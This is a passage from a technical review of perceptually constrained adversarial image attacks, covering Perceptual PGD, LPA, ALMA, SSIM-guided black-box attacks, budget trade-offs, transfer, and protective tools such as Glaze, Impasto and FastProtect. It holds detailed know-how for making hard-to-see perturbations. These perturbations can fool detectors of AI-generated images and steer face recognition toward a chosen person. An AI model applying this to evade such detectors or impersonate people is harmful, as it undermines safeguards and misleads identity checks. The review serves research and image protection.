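Suppose changing either of two pixels would raise the loss equally, but LPIPS is ten times as sensitive to one of them. The formula then changes the other pixel 100 times as much, whereas ordinary PGD would change both by the same amount.

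The formula is impractical to compute directly because the matrix JᵀJ has about 22.7 billion entries for a 224 by 224 colour image. Laidlaw and colleagues instead approximate the answer with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying JᵀJ by one vector at a time, so they never have to construct the full matrix.

They tried two ways of bringing an image back inside the limit. Bisection searches the straight line between the perturbed image and the original, halving the interval ten times to find the point where the distance equals the limit. This works even if the set of acceptable images is non-convex, because the distance changes continuously along the line, but it rarely finds the nearest acceptable image. Newton's method follows the gradient of the distance and usually reaches the limit in two or three steps.

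The choice between bisection and Newton's method affects how strong the attack appears. Laidlaw and colleagues used Perceptual PGD to attack a classifier trained to resist perceptual attacks. When they measured distance with AlexNet, the classifier's accuracy was 45.2% with bisection and 28.7% with Newton's method. When they used the classifier's own activations instead, the order reversed, with accuracy at 43.3% for bisection and 49.7% for Newton's method.

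Their other method, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), is simpler. Despite its name, it uses the penalty formula given above, with a search for the weight and a projection at the end:

1. Add a little random noise to the original and set the weight to 0.01.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss minus the penalty.
3. Make a small trial move in that direction to measure how fast LPIPS changes, then choose the step length that gives the desired change in LPIPS. This change shrinks from the full budget to a tenth of it over the run.
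4. After the last step, multiply the weight by ten if the image is outside the budget. Repeat the run until there have been five.
5. If the final image is still outside, project it back.

LPA was the stronger of the two attacks, reducing the most resistant classifier in the study to 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of ordinary photographs in 100 categories. Like Perceptual PGD, LPA adds noise (step 1) to move the image away from the one point where the distance has no usable gradient.

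### Computing cost and budget overruns

A forward pass runs an image through a network, and a backward pass computes a gradient. Laidlaw and colleagues' formulas give 612 forward and 412 backward passes for LPA, with the 40 steps they use for testing and AlexNet as the separate measuring network. Perceptual PGD needs about 800 forward passes with ten-step bisection, and ordinary PGD needs 40 forward and 40 backward passes.

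Training a classifier requires attacking each image repeatedly, so Laidlaw and colleagues use Fast-LPA to reduce the computation. It raises the weight from 1 to 10 within a single run and skips the final projection, so some images exceed the limit. They consider this acceptable in training but not in evaluation. The overruns do affect the trained classifier's robustness. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with a nominal limit of 0.5 and no projection withstood every attack in a set of four others on 21.9% of images. Adding the projection reduced this to 5.8%, close to the 4.9% for training without projection at a limit of 0.4.

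Rony and colleagues reduced the computation with ALMA, which minimises the distance under the condition that the classifier errs. The multiplier therefore applies to the condition rather than the distance. It rises while the classifier is still right and falls once the classifier is wrong. Updating it at every step made it fluctuate, so they smooth it with a moving average. On one handwritten digit, smoothing reduced the L2 norm of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. To deal with the flat start, ALMA takes its first step along the classifier's gradient and searches for the step length that raises the distance by a chosen amount.

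On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, averaged over three classifiers, all the LPIPS attacks they compared succeeded every time but at different distances:

| Method | Median LPIPS | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA, 100 steps | 0.0159 | 100 | 100 |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 0.0113 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Penalty with a search for the weight | 0.0207 | 4,950 | 4,944 |
| LPA with a search for the budget | 0.0579 | 1,211 | 1,201 |

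The comparison is somewhat unfair to LPA, which is designed to do as much damage as possible within a given budget, not to find the smallest perturbation that works. On CIFAR-10, the plain penalty method found smaller distances than ALMA (0.0047 against 0.0060), but it used more than six times as many passes.

The metric also has to be implemented correctly. Rony and colleagues tested PerC-AL, an existing attack based on the CIEDE2000 colour difference, and its median distance on ImageNet was 3.42, compared with 0.63 for ALMA. They then found errors in PerC-AL's implementation of the colour formula that made both the distances and the gradients wrong.

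### Two other uses of SSIM

All the methods so far need the gradients of the model under attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the output, but can still compute SSIM from the original and altered images. Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, rank the pixels by SSIM gradient and keep the 66% with the lowest values. From these, their attack picks 20 at random and changes them by one level, with the same sign in red, green and blue to avoid shifts in hue. It submits one version with the changes added and one with them subtracted, then keeps whichever lowers the loss more. If neither helps in 20 attempts, it changes the image anyway to avoid getting stuck.

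An attack that falls below the SSIM minimum of 0.95 counts as a failure. On CIFAR-10, the method succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,593 queries, compared with 26,639 for a baseline that worked pixel by pixel. On a face recognition system, it made 95.8% of photos resemble a chosen other person, using about 13,400 queries each. In a preliminary test on the same faces, the attack succeeded 94.2% of the time with the ranking and 72% of the time when it could pick pixels anywhere.

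However, the SSIM gradient is zero at every pixel of the untouched image, so the first ranking is arbitrary. The number of queries is also an obstacle when a service limits or charges for them. Even with the minimum, Gragnaniello and colleagues report visible distortion on a small face photo that was hard to attack.

*Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) removes the non-convexity instead. It replaces SSIM with a more manageable variant and requires the perturbed image to stay inside a convex "perceptual quality ball". In a convex problem, every local optimum is also a global one, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor solution. This guarantee covers only the simplified problem. A classifier's loss is not convex, so a convex formulation has to approximate it, and the approximation is accurate only near the current image. A perturbation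 inside the ball may also violate a limit set on standard SSIM.

### Constraints in papers from 2025 and 2026

These methods date from 2019 to 2021. Recent work still uses their ideas, but often as an extra term alongside an L-infinity bound. *ARMOR++* combines the two, as described above. *MS-GAGA* (2025), also on fooling deepfake detectors, adds 0.3 × (1 − SSIM) to the loss of a PGD attack. This term has no budget, so it penalises even small changes. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) also uses fixed weights, by default 50 for a pixel term and 200 for a term on the image's internal encoding.

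Some papers depart further from pixel bounds. *DASH* (2025) constrains the perturbation with SSIM instead of a norm and reports similar results with LPIPS. Like ALMA, *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses an augmented Lagrangian. It has a separate multiplier for each of several constraints, but none of them is a perceptual metric. *Anti-I2V* (2026), which protects photos from conversion into video, also uses no perceptual metric. It perturbs the image in CIELAB colour space and in its spatial frequencies instead of in red, green and blue.

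Most attacks still constrain the perturbation to a fixed range, according to Guo and colleagues. Protection against fine-tuning does the same. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) describes a norm bound with PGD as the common formulation for three well-known tools, Mist, SimAC and MetaCloak. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) train a generator that produces a protective perturbation in about one second. They apply the same bound of 12/255 to their method and nine earlier ones, and compute LPIPS and PSNR only afterwards. Clipping suits such work because it takes almost no computation, even inside a training loop, and sets the same stated limit for every method.

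Perturbations with the same budget can differ in visibility, at least as LPIPS measures it. At 12/255, the face photos that Park and colleagues tested had an average LPIPS of 0.174 with one method and 0.244 with another. The score also depends on the image. *IPV-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of protection against image-to-video generators, found an average LPIPS of 0.17 on artworks and 0.27 on natural scenes at a fixed budget.

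## Why a tighter limit weakens the perturbation

Tightening a similarity limit removes images from the allowed set and adds none, so it can never raise the highest attainable attack loss. That loss stays the same if the best adversarial image is still allowed. Otherwise, the remaining images were already available and did no better. This holds for any model and any metric, provided the new set lies inside the old one. Raising an SSIM minimum from 0.90 to 0.95 meets that condition, but replacing an SSIM limit with an LPIPS limit does not.

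Real optimisers don't always find the best image, and some do worse when the limit is looser. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images using ten steps of PGD. Against one detector, success fell from 96.1% at an L-infinity bound of 8/255 to 93.7% at 16/255 and 91.6% at 32/255, even though the optimiser had full access to that detector. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 32/255, so the drop came from the search, which used a step size three times as large at the two larger bounds.

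### The best gain for a given visibility

For small changes, a model's loss is roughly linear. Changing the image by d raises the loss by about gᵀd, where g is the gradient: multiply each pixel change by its gradient value and add up the results. Similarity metrics behave differently. Both 1 − SSIM and squared LPIPS are flat at the original image, so they grow with the square of a small change:

visibility² ≈ dᵀMd

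The matrix M describes how strongly the metric responds to changes in each pixel value and each pair of values. For LPIPS as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, M is the JᵀJ in their step formula. For the L2 norm, M is the identity matrix. The problem is to maximize gᵀd while keeping dᵀMd at or below e², where e is the visibility budget.

1. At the best point, g must be parallel to the gradient of dᵀMd, which is 2Md. Otherwise the optimiser could move along the edge of the allowed set and gain more. So d = M⁻¹g / k for some number k.
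2. The best perturbation uses the whole budget, because a longer step in the same direction always gains more. Setting dᵀMd = e² gives k = √(gᵀM⁻¹g) / e.
3. Putting this d into gᵀd gives the result:

best gain = e × √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives the equivalent result for Lp norms. Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted-sum calculation, described earlier, is the L-infinity case.

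An image with two pixel values can show the effect of M. Suppose the first value is in a smooth sky and the second is in gravel, and the metric weights squared changes in the sky nine times as heavily, so M = diag(9, 1). The gradient is g = (3, 4). The table compares three perturbations, all scaled to visibility e.

| Perturbation | Change in sky | Change in gravel | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
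| Visibility-aware, along M⁻¹g | 0.08e | 0.97e | 4.12e |
| Plain L2, along g | 0.30e | 0.41e | 2.54e |
| Equal steps, as in PGD | 0.32e | 0.32e | 2.21e |

The visibility-aware perturbation gains 62% more than the plain L2 one because it barely changes the sky. That advantage depends on the gradient. If the model's output depended only on the sky value, with g = (5, 0), both perturbations would gain 1.67e.

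A better metric can therefore improve the trade-off but not remove it, because every gain in the table is still a multiple of e, so halving e halves them all. DSSIM scales with e² rather than e, so cutting the DSSIM limit to a quarter halves the gain, as long as the changes are small enough for the approximation to hold.

### What common pixel bounds mean in SSIM and LPIPS

Eddoubi and colleagues perturbed 24,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels at three L-infinity bounds and compared the results with the originals. On a subset of 5,000 images, they also attacked each of the seven detectors with perturbations computed on the other six. They measure an attack's success as the percentage by which it lowers a detector's AUROC, a score for how reliably the detector ranks AI-generated images above real ones.

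| L-infinity bound | Mean SSIM | Equivalent DSSIM | Mean LPIPS | Mean transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.09 | 70.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.185 | 0.24 | 81.7% |
| 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.265 | 0.40 | 88.7% |

Eddoubi and colleagues do not call any of these perturbations imperceptible, because they argue that low distortion on a metric is not evidence that a change is too small to see. They describe the changes at 16/255 and 32/255 as clearly measurable structural damage.

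The conversion is only a rough guide for other images and attacks. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean SSIM of 0.892 and a mean LPIPS of 0.067 at 8/255, compared with an LPIPS of 0.074 from cropping two pixels and resizing the image. Close inspection still revealed the perturbation in a minority of images, and the paper does not claim it is invisible. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average LPIPS at 16/255 of 0.155 for plain PGD and 0.343 for another attack.

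### Why success levels off

According to the formula, doubling e doubles the gain. In the RAID results, however, doubling e from 8/255 to 16/255 adds 11 points of success, and doubling it again to 32/255 adds only seven.

Loosening the limit adds little once an attack already fools the model on nearly every image. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the LPIPS limit of LPA, their penalty-based attack, from 0.25 to 0.5, its success rate rose from 76.5% to 98.4%. Doubling the limit again added only 1.6 points. Across the same three limits, the share of image pairs that people judged to be different rose from 14% to 27% to 45%.

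The linear approximation also becomes less accurate as the image moves away from the original. For example, *S⁴ST* (2024) describes how, in attacks that aim at a chosen label, the surrogate's confidence in that label quickly approaches 1, the gradient almost vanishes, and the perturbation overfits the surrogate. Pixel values also can't go below black or above white, so some of a large budget is unusable in very dark and very bright areas.

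On the flat part of the curve, a tighter limit weakens the perturbation only slightly. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that raising the budget above its default increased attack success only marginally but clearly worsened SSIM and LPIPS. Where the flat part begins depends on the task. *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) tested protective perturbations against two image editors at bounds from 2/255 to 16/255. The smallest bound already disrupted the edits noticeably, but only the largest is described as making the people in them unrecognisable.

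### Success at equal visibility

A fair comparison between metrics requires perturbations that people notice equally often. Laidlaw and colleagues measured perceptibility as the share of image pairs that online participants judged to be different. Their most striking results are that Perceptual PGD cut the accuracy of a perceptually trained classifier to 8.2%, and LPA cut it to 0%. These come from the largest budgets, at which participants noticed 25% and 45% of the changes. The smaller budgets allow closer matches:

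| Attack | Budget | Perceptibility | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2/255 | 7% | 30.4% |
| L2 | 2.35 | 8% | 40.6% |
| Perceptual PGD | LPIPS 0.25 | 7% | 47.9% |
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L2 | 4.7 | 12% | 59.0% |
| LPA | LPIPS 0.25 | 14% | 76.5% |

Participants also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so the first three attacks were barely noticeable. Among attacks that were about equally noticeable, the LPIPS-limited ones succeeded most often, as we would expect from the two-pixel example.

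But each attack in this table faced a classifier trained to resist that same attack, so the success rates partly reflect how well the training worked. Another experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues avoids this problem by testing the attacks on a single perceptually trained classifier. Its accuracy was 45.0% under L-infinity attacks at 4/255, 37.7% under L2 attacks at 4.7, and 29.2% under Perceptual PGD at 0.5. Participants in the perceptibility study noticed 11%, 12% and 9% of the changes at those budgets, respectively. The comparison between the two sets of results is approximate because the study used images computed against other classifiers. Still, the attacks rank in the same order as in the table, even though this classifier was trained against perceptual attacks.

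Dai and colleagues argue that transfer and invisibility seem to conflict only because attacks are compared at the same pixel bound. Plain PGD looks cleaner than stronger attacks at 16/255, but its average success across eight models, including the surrogate, is only 32%. When they varied the bound from 2/255 to 32/255, the stronger attacks matched that rate at much smaller bounds and with better similarity scores. At about 63% success, their best attack had an LPIPS of 0.042, compared with 0.320 for an attack that uses a just-noticeable-difference map.

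This is a good argument against ranking attacks at a single bound. But for any one attack, higher success still comes with worse scores, so a tighter limit weakens the perturbation. Dai and colleagues used no human observers, which they name as a limitation.

Dai and colleagues' method improves the trade-off between visibility and attack success by penalising the largest pixel change. Adding this penalty to a common attack at 16/255 lowered LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and slightly raised success, from 42.9% to 44.2%. The largest change usually stayed at the bound, but they suggest that fewer pixels reached it. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports that, for attacks that limit the sum of all changes, capping large local changes similarly reduced learned perceptual distance while success remained high.

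### Extra budget for transfer and processing

The formula assumes that the optimiser has the target model's own gradient. A perturbation computed on a surrogate model follows the surrogate's gradient instead. Demontis and colleagues show that, under an L2 limit, the gain on the target is then multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is 0.25, the same gain requires a limit four times as large.

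When the surrogate's gradients have almost nothing in common with the target's, even a much larger budget hardly helps. Some detectors in RAID build on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Perturbations computed on one of these lowered the AUROC of a detector with a different architecture by 2.4% at 8/255 and by only 6.3% at 32/255. Perturbations computed on all six other detectors lowered it by 53.8% and 95.8% at the same budgets. A method designed for transfer can also work with a smaller budget. Eddoubi and colleagues tested one that averaged 85.7% success at 8/255, more than PGD achieved at 16/255. A larger budget cannot reduce the maximum loss attainable on the surrogate, but it can make the attack less effective against the target. Against one detector, the same method's success fell from 90.6% at 8/255 to 70.9% at 32/255.

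Compression and resizing reduce the gain by removing part of the perturbation. Suppose half of the gradient's squared length lies in fine detail that compression discards. Under an L2 limit, an optimiser that doesn't account for compression loses half its gain and needs a limit twice as large to recover the full gain. An optimiser that accounts for compression puts the whole perturbation into patterns that survive it, so it keeps 71% of the gain and needs a limit only about 1.4 times as large.

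Eddoubi and colleagues did not design their attack to withstand compression. Against one CLIP-based detector, JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the attack's success rate from 75.3% to 21.4% when the perturbation limit was 8/255, but only from 88.9% to 65.2% when it was 32/255. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels reduced the success rate to 14.9% even at the largest limit.

### Extra budget for corrupting training

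Changing a model's prediction for one image requires altering only that image, while corrupting training works only through the model's weights. Demontis and colleagues write the training attack as two nested problems. The inner one trains a model on the altered data, and the outer one chooses the alteration so that the trained model does badly on clean images. The attack's effect therefore depends on how much the alteration changes the weights and how much that change harms the model.

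Clean images in the training set weaken the first of these effects. If one photo in twenty is perturbed, the perturbed photos contribute only about a twentieth of the average training gradient. The maker of the perturbation may also not know the future model's architecture or training settings. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) reports that one family of poisoning methods, which moves images towards a target in a surrogate's feature extractor, is brittle under those conditions. Fawkes and Glaze both work by affecting a model's training, and both protect better with larger perceptual budgets.

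The extra budget is not always necessary. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), which perturbs training images so that models trained on them learn little of use, limits changes to 8/255 for small images and 16/255 for ImageNet photographs. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) uses 8/255 and keeps classifiers close to random guessing, even after JPEG compression and a filter that removes fine detail. Many attacks on finished models use limits at least as large. But the method perturbs the entire training set with patterns that images of the same class share, and someone protecting their own photos rarely controls the rest of the data.

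The effect was also much weaker on a model already trained on other data. When the same researchers fine-tuned the last layers of CLIP on fully perturbed images, its accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 90.5% after fine-tuning on clean ones. Five earlier methods each lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

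## Where the changes land and which artifacts people see

The metric that limits a perturbation also influences where the image changes. An L-infinity bound tends to spread the changes evenly, while SSIM penalizes them less in textured areas. The same very faint noise lowers SSIM about 28 times less in the gravel patch described earlier than in the patch of sky. If the model is equally sensitive to both patches, the best perturbation therefore changes the gravel pixels about 28 times as much.

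Illustrations in flat colours have little texture to mask changes. The Glaze team says on its website that the tool's changes are more visible on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds, although version 2.0 reduced the problem. *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduces the protection tool FastProtect, also reports that perturbations meant to prevent imitation are especially noticeable on cartoons and illustrations.

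### Typical traces

| Trace | Where it shows most | What permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | Skin, sky, flat colour | An L-infinity bound allows as much change in smooth areas as in busy ones |
| Swirls and repeated patterns | Smooth backgrounds | An L-infinity bound limits each pixel separately, so neighbouring pixels can change together and form shapes |
| Isolated dots | Anywhere smooth | An L2 limit allows large changes to a few pixels |
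| Blotches | Light, even areas | SSIM barely penalises gradual changes in brightness, and LPIPS can miss them too |
| Colour shifts | Skin, greys, familiar objects | Greyscale metrics ignore colour changes that leave the grey value the same |
| False edges and halos | Beside outlines | An SSIM window that contains a strong edge hides weaker changes next to it |

SSIM penalises blotches far less than grain. Raising a whole window from 120 to 128 gives a DSSIM of only 0.001, while fine noise of four levels on the flat patch gives 0.097. An optimiser under an SSIM limit can therefore make larger changes as blotches than as grain, provided the blotches fade out gradually. LPIPS may also penalise slow changes in brightness or colour only lightly, because it doesn't measure the overall strength of the activations.

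Colour shifts that a greyscale metric ignores can still be easy to see. Shamsabadi (2020) notes in *ColorFool* that even small changes to hue or saturation can produce obvious distortions because the resulting colours look unnatural.

### How averaging hides local damage

On the two patches used earlier, noise of four levels gives a DSSIM of 0.097 where the image is flat and 0.0043 where it is textured. Suppose the budget is a mean DSSIM of 0.007, and a share f of the windows is flat:

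0.097 × f + 0.0043 × (1 − f) = 0.007

The solution is f = 0.029, so an image can meet the budget while about 2.9% of its windows are flat areas that have become clearly noisier. In a 512 by 512 pixel image, that is a square about 86 pixels wide, large enough to contain a face in a group photo.

The optimiser can also concentrate the damage. If it leaves the rest of the picture untouched, it can add noise of ten levels to 2.3% of the windows, all of them flat, and still have a mean of 0.007. SSIM penalises this noise heavily, but adding it may still be the best use of the budget if the model depends mainly on a small smooth area, such as a cheek.

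One remedy is to limit the worst window instead of the average. If no window may exceed 0.007, the flat patch can carry noise of only about one level, while the textured patch can carry about five. A limit this strict can greatly weaken the perturbation, and a single window can make the whole image fail. A compromise is to limit the average of the worst 1% of windows. In the example above, that average is 0.097, nearly 14 times the 0.007 limit, so the image would fail.

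Neither version fixes what SSIM misses within a window, such as colour shifts and noise beside strong edges.

### Just-noticeable-difference maps

A just-noticeable-difference (JND) map sets local limits before the optimisation starts. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, attribute the poor appearance of many transfer attacks to their uniform pixel bound. They replace it with an allowance computed from texture (T) and background brightness (L):

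allowance = T + L − 0.3 × min(T, L)

A smooth sky with a brightness of 200 has T = 0 and L = 4.7, so its allowance is 4.7 levels. A textured area with the same brightness and T = 15 has an allowance of 18.3 levels.

Wang and colleagues had to multiply the map by 2.2 to 2.35 to match the success of attacks with a uniform bound of 14 levels. At this strength, the map still controls how the changes are distributed, but the sky may change by 10 or 11 levels. That is less than 14 but more than twice the estimated threshold of visibility, so the map no longer keeps the changes invisible.

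A second version works on frequencies. It divides the image into 8×8-pixel blocks, represents each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and sets a separate limit on how much each pattern can change. Ten volunteers compared perturbed images with the originals for two seconds each and rated them from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion). The table shows the mean rating, with average attack success on six other models in brackets.

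| Base attack | Uniform bound | JND map on pixels | JND limits on frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1.79 (27.8%) | 2.88 (27.8%) | 3.79 (29.8%) |
| Momentum method | 2.12 (38.6%) | 3.17 (38.8%) | 3.80 (39.5%) |
| Diverse inputs method | 2.15 (49.5%) | 3.15 (50.3%) | 3.58 (50.5%) |

The improvement is large, though even the best ratings are below 4, the score for slight distortion. Wang and colleagues describe it as free because average success did not fall. For the frequency version, however, whether success falls depends on the model under attack. With the diverse inputs method, success fell from 73.6% to 60.5% against one ordinary network but rose from 32.1% to 49.2% against one hardened network.

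### Moving changes into fine detail

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, limit the coarse content of the perturbation. Their attack, SSAH, works as follows:

1. Split the original and the perturbed image into coarse and fine components with a wavelet transform.
2. Discard the fine components and rebuild both images. With the simple wavelet they use, this replaces each block of two by two pixels with its average.
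3. Add up the absolute differences between the two rebuilt images and multiply the sum by 0.1.
4. Add an attack loss, which moves the image's features away from the original's and towards those of a very different image.
5. Change the perturbed image to reduce the total, and repeat.

Luo and colleagues tested SSAH on ImageNet photographs. They measured the L2 norm, the coarse change left after step 2, and the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the activations they produce in a neural network. Low values mean that the perturbed photographs resemble the originals. C&W is an older attack that searches for a perturbation with a small L2 norm.

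| Attack | Success | L2 norm | Coarse change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 99.98% | 54.97 | 17.41 | 45.51 |
| C&W | 99.27% | 1.51 | 0.67 | 12.14 |
| SSAH without the coarse limit | 98.56% | 2.34 | 1.05 | 4.63 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 1.81 | 0.06 | 3.90 |

The limit removed nearly all the coarse change and lowered the success rate by about half a percentage point. C&W had the smallest L2 norm, but Luo and colleagues show an example in which its noise is easy to see on a smooth background. The coarse-change score is weaker evidence than the FID, because SSAH directly minimises a quantity very similar to that score.

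During the optimisation, SSAH's changes gradually moved to edges and complex textures. The limit does not require this, because a checkerboard of single-pixel changes leaves every two-by-two average unchanged and so incurs no penalty on either sky or gravel. The classifier probably responds more to fine detail around edges, which would explain the movement.

Restricting a perturbation to fine detail may also make it less effective against defended models. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work which found that coarse perturbations are easier to see but especially effective against these models. On CIFAR-10, SSAH reduced the accuracy of one defended classifier from 89.98% to 60.43%, but it was much less effective against another.

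### Hiding changes in colour

Texture-based limits cannot help much with a large area of smooth colour. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, use the eye's uneven sensitivity to colour instead. They show that the same random noise, up to 15 levels in either direction, is visible in the green channel of a vivid green square but not in the blue one.

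The faster method, PerC-AL, alternates between changing the image to increase the classifier's error while the classifier is right, and reducing the CIEDE2000 colour difference from the original once it is wrong. On 1,000 photographs, with a chosen wrong label for each, the largest pixel change averaged 17.0 for PerC-AL and 7.6 for DDN, an attack that minimises the L2 norm. The total colour difference was 57 for PerC-AL and 112 for DDN.

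These totals combine 299 by 299 pixels, so dividing them by 299 gives a typical difference per pixel of 0.19 and 0.37. Both are well below the visibility threshold of about 1, though individual areas may exceed it. Rony and colleagues describe differences from 1 to 2 as visible on close examination and from 2 to 10 as visible at a glance. The advantage matters more when the classifier must be confidently wrong. In that test, the typical difference was 0.39 for PerC-AL, 0.80 for DDN, and 1.93 for an iterative attack with an L-infinity bound.

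The colour figures need some caution because Rony and colleagues found errors in PerC-AL's implementation of the formula. The green square does not depend on that code, and Zhao and colleagues also show visibly cleaner images. They acknowledge that their method performs poorly in smooth areas with little colour, such as a pale wall or an overcast sky. Adding a texture weight moved changes from smooth areas to busy ones, so the two approaches can be combined.

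*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) measures colour difference as the older straight-line distance in CIELAB because it is easier to optimise than CIEDE2000. Zhao and colleagues consider the straight-line distance less faithful to human perception than CIEDE2000.

### Impasto's maps for artwork

Moving changes out of smooth areas is harder when the aim is to prevent imitation of an artist's style, because a generator can evidently learn the style from whatever areas are left unperturbed. In *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*, Ahn, Ahn and colleagues (2024) perturbed only the central or facial area of paintings. Imitations then had an FID of 260.2 from the originals, compared with 299.1 when they perturbed the whole picture. A higher FID here means stronger protection, because the imitations resemble the artwork less.

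Their method, Impasto, therefore perturbs the whole image but varies the strength. It attaches to existing tools and adds three components:

- A perceptual map combines five estimates of where people notice changes, based on brightness, contrast, spatial frequency and two measures of local variation. Impasto adjusts their weights for each picture.
- A difficulty map compares the original and protected images after a short pass through a diffusion model and varies the strength according to the LPIPS distance between the results.
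- A set of penalties limits LPIPS and coarse changes, mainly where the perceptual map is high. Another uses CLIP to keep the image close to the phrase "Noise-free image".

Ahn and colleagues adjusted the strength of each tool so that protection was similar with and without Impasto. They measured visible change with DISTS, another distance based on a network's activations, where 0 means the images are identical.

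| Base tool | Paintings, DISTS | Paintings, FID | Cartoons, DISTS | Cartoons, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 0.181 → 0.158 | 277.6 → 281.0 | 0.249 → 0.206 | 155.9 → 157.7 |
| AdvDM | 0.167 → 0.135 | 269.0 → 269.2 | 0.241 → 0.231 | 153.5 → 155.6 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.151 → 0.138 | 266.1 → 270.9 | 0.260 → 0.234 | 160.6 → 161.0 |
| Mist | 0.167 → 0.144 | 272.2 → 273.0 | 0.256 → 0.238 | 158.7 → 158.3 |
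| Diff-Protect | 0.175 → 0.153 | 273.8 → 275.4 | 0.258 → 0.236 | 159.2 → 160.1 |

Impasto lowered DISTS in every case and barely affected protection, but every cartoon score with Impasto is worse than every painting score without it. Although DISTS may not be perfectly comparable between the two kinds of art, the gap is consistent with the Glaze team's warning about flat colour.

When Ahn and colleagues replaced the perceptual map with a random one in the full system, DISTS barely changed (0.158 instead of 0.159), but protection weakened, with FID falling from 279.3 to 268.1. The random map reduced the perturbation's overall strength by about as much as the real map did, and DISTS apparently reflected little else. The real map's measured benefit was therefore better protection at about the same DISTS score, which suggests that it does not hide changes quite as one would expect.

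The reasoning behind the difficulty map is also unclear, because Ahn and colleagues first interpret a large difference after the diffusion pass as a sign that an image is easy to protect, then as a sign that it needs more protection. Adding the map had a small measured effect, changing DISTS from 0.159 to 0.157 and FID from 279.2 to 281.0.

Sixty people also took a comparison test in which they saw the original image and chose the better-looking of two protected versions, one with Impasto and one without. They also chose the lower-quality of two imitations. The test had eight questions for PhotoGuard and nine for AdvDM, and Ahn and colleagues report that it confirmed Impasto's effectiveness. But a preference between two protected images doesn't show that either looks untouched, and Ahn and colleagues describe Impasto's traces on cartoons as "nearly invisible unless examined closely".

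### FastProtect's map of the actual changes

Impasto takes about 30 seconds for a 512-pixel image on a powerful graphics card, while PhotoGuard alone takes about ten. FastProtect avoids optimising each image by computing its perturbations in advance. It picks one of three target patterns based on the image's complexity, then one of four perturbations prepared for that target. It also adds a general perturbation for the same target.

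To adjust the strength locally, the tool then makes a provisional protected copy and computes an LPIPS map of its differences from the original. It reduces the perturbation to roughly 40% where the map shows the most noticeable changes and strengthens it where they are least noticeable. Impasto's five estimates, by contrast, come from the original alone. *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* argues that a map made before the perturbation exists may not match what people see afterwards.

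At the same nominal strength, FastProtect had a DISTS of 0.048 on paintings and 0.186 on cartoons. PhotoGuard's scores were 0.165 and 0.221, but it also protected more strongly, with an FID of 377.4 instead of 348.0 on paintings. A comparison at similar protection is more useful:

| Images | FastProtect, DISTS | FastProtect, FID | PhotoGuard, DISTS | PhotoGuard, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.155 | 223.0 | 0.203 | 223.0 |
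| Faces | 0.149 | 308.9 | 0.189 | 308.7 |
| Paintings | 0.110 | 356.1 | 0.107 | 350.9 |

FastProtect left clearly less visible change on objects and faces, as measured by DISTS, but had no clear advantage on paintings. Its main gain is speed. It takes about 0.04 seconds per image on a graphics card, compared with seven seconds for PhotoGuard in the same tests.

### How Glaze and Nightshade follow the picture

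In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) tested Glaze and Nightshade, a related tool that aims to make generators associate words with the wrong images. They ran both at default settings and concluded that the perturbations follow the picture's edges, shading and texture, unlike independent noise.

The best support comes from their frequency analysis, which separates an image into waves of different fineness and direction. In a rendered picture of a hand, Glaze's changes lay mainly along the directions already dominant in the hand's shading, whereas independent noise would spread over all directions. A cube and a scene with a tent gave similar results for both tools. Such changes should look more like slightly altered shading or brushwork than like static.

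The results for the coarsest waves are less consistent. In one analysis of the same cube, both tools weakened these waves, but in another, both strengthened them. So it is unclear whether Glaze adds the broad, faint blotches that a feature-based limit might allow.

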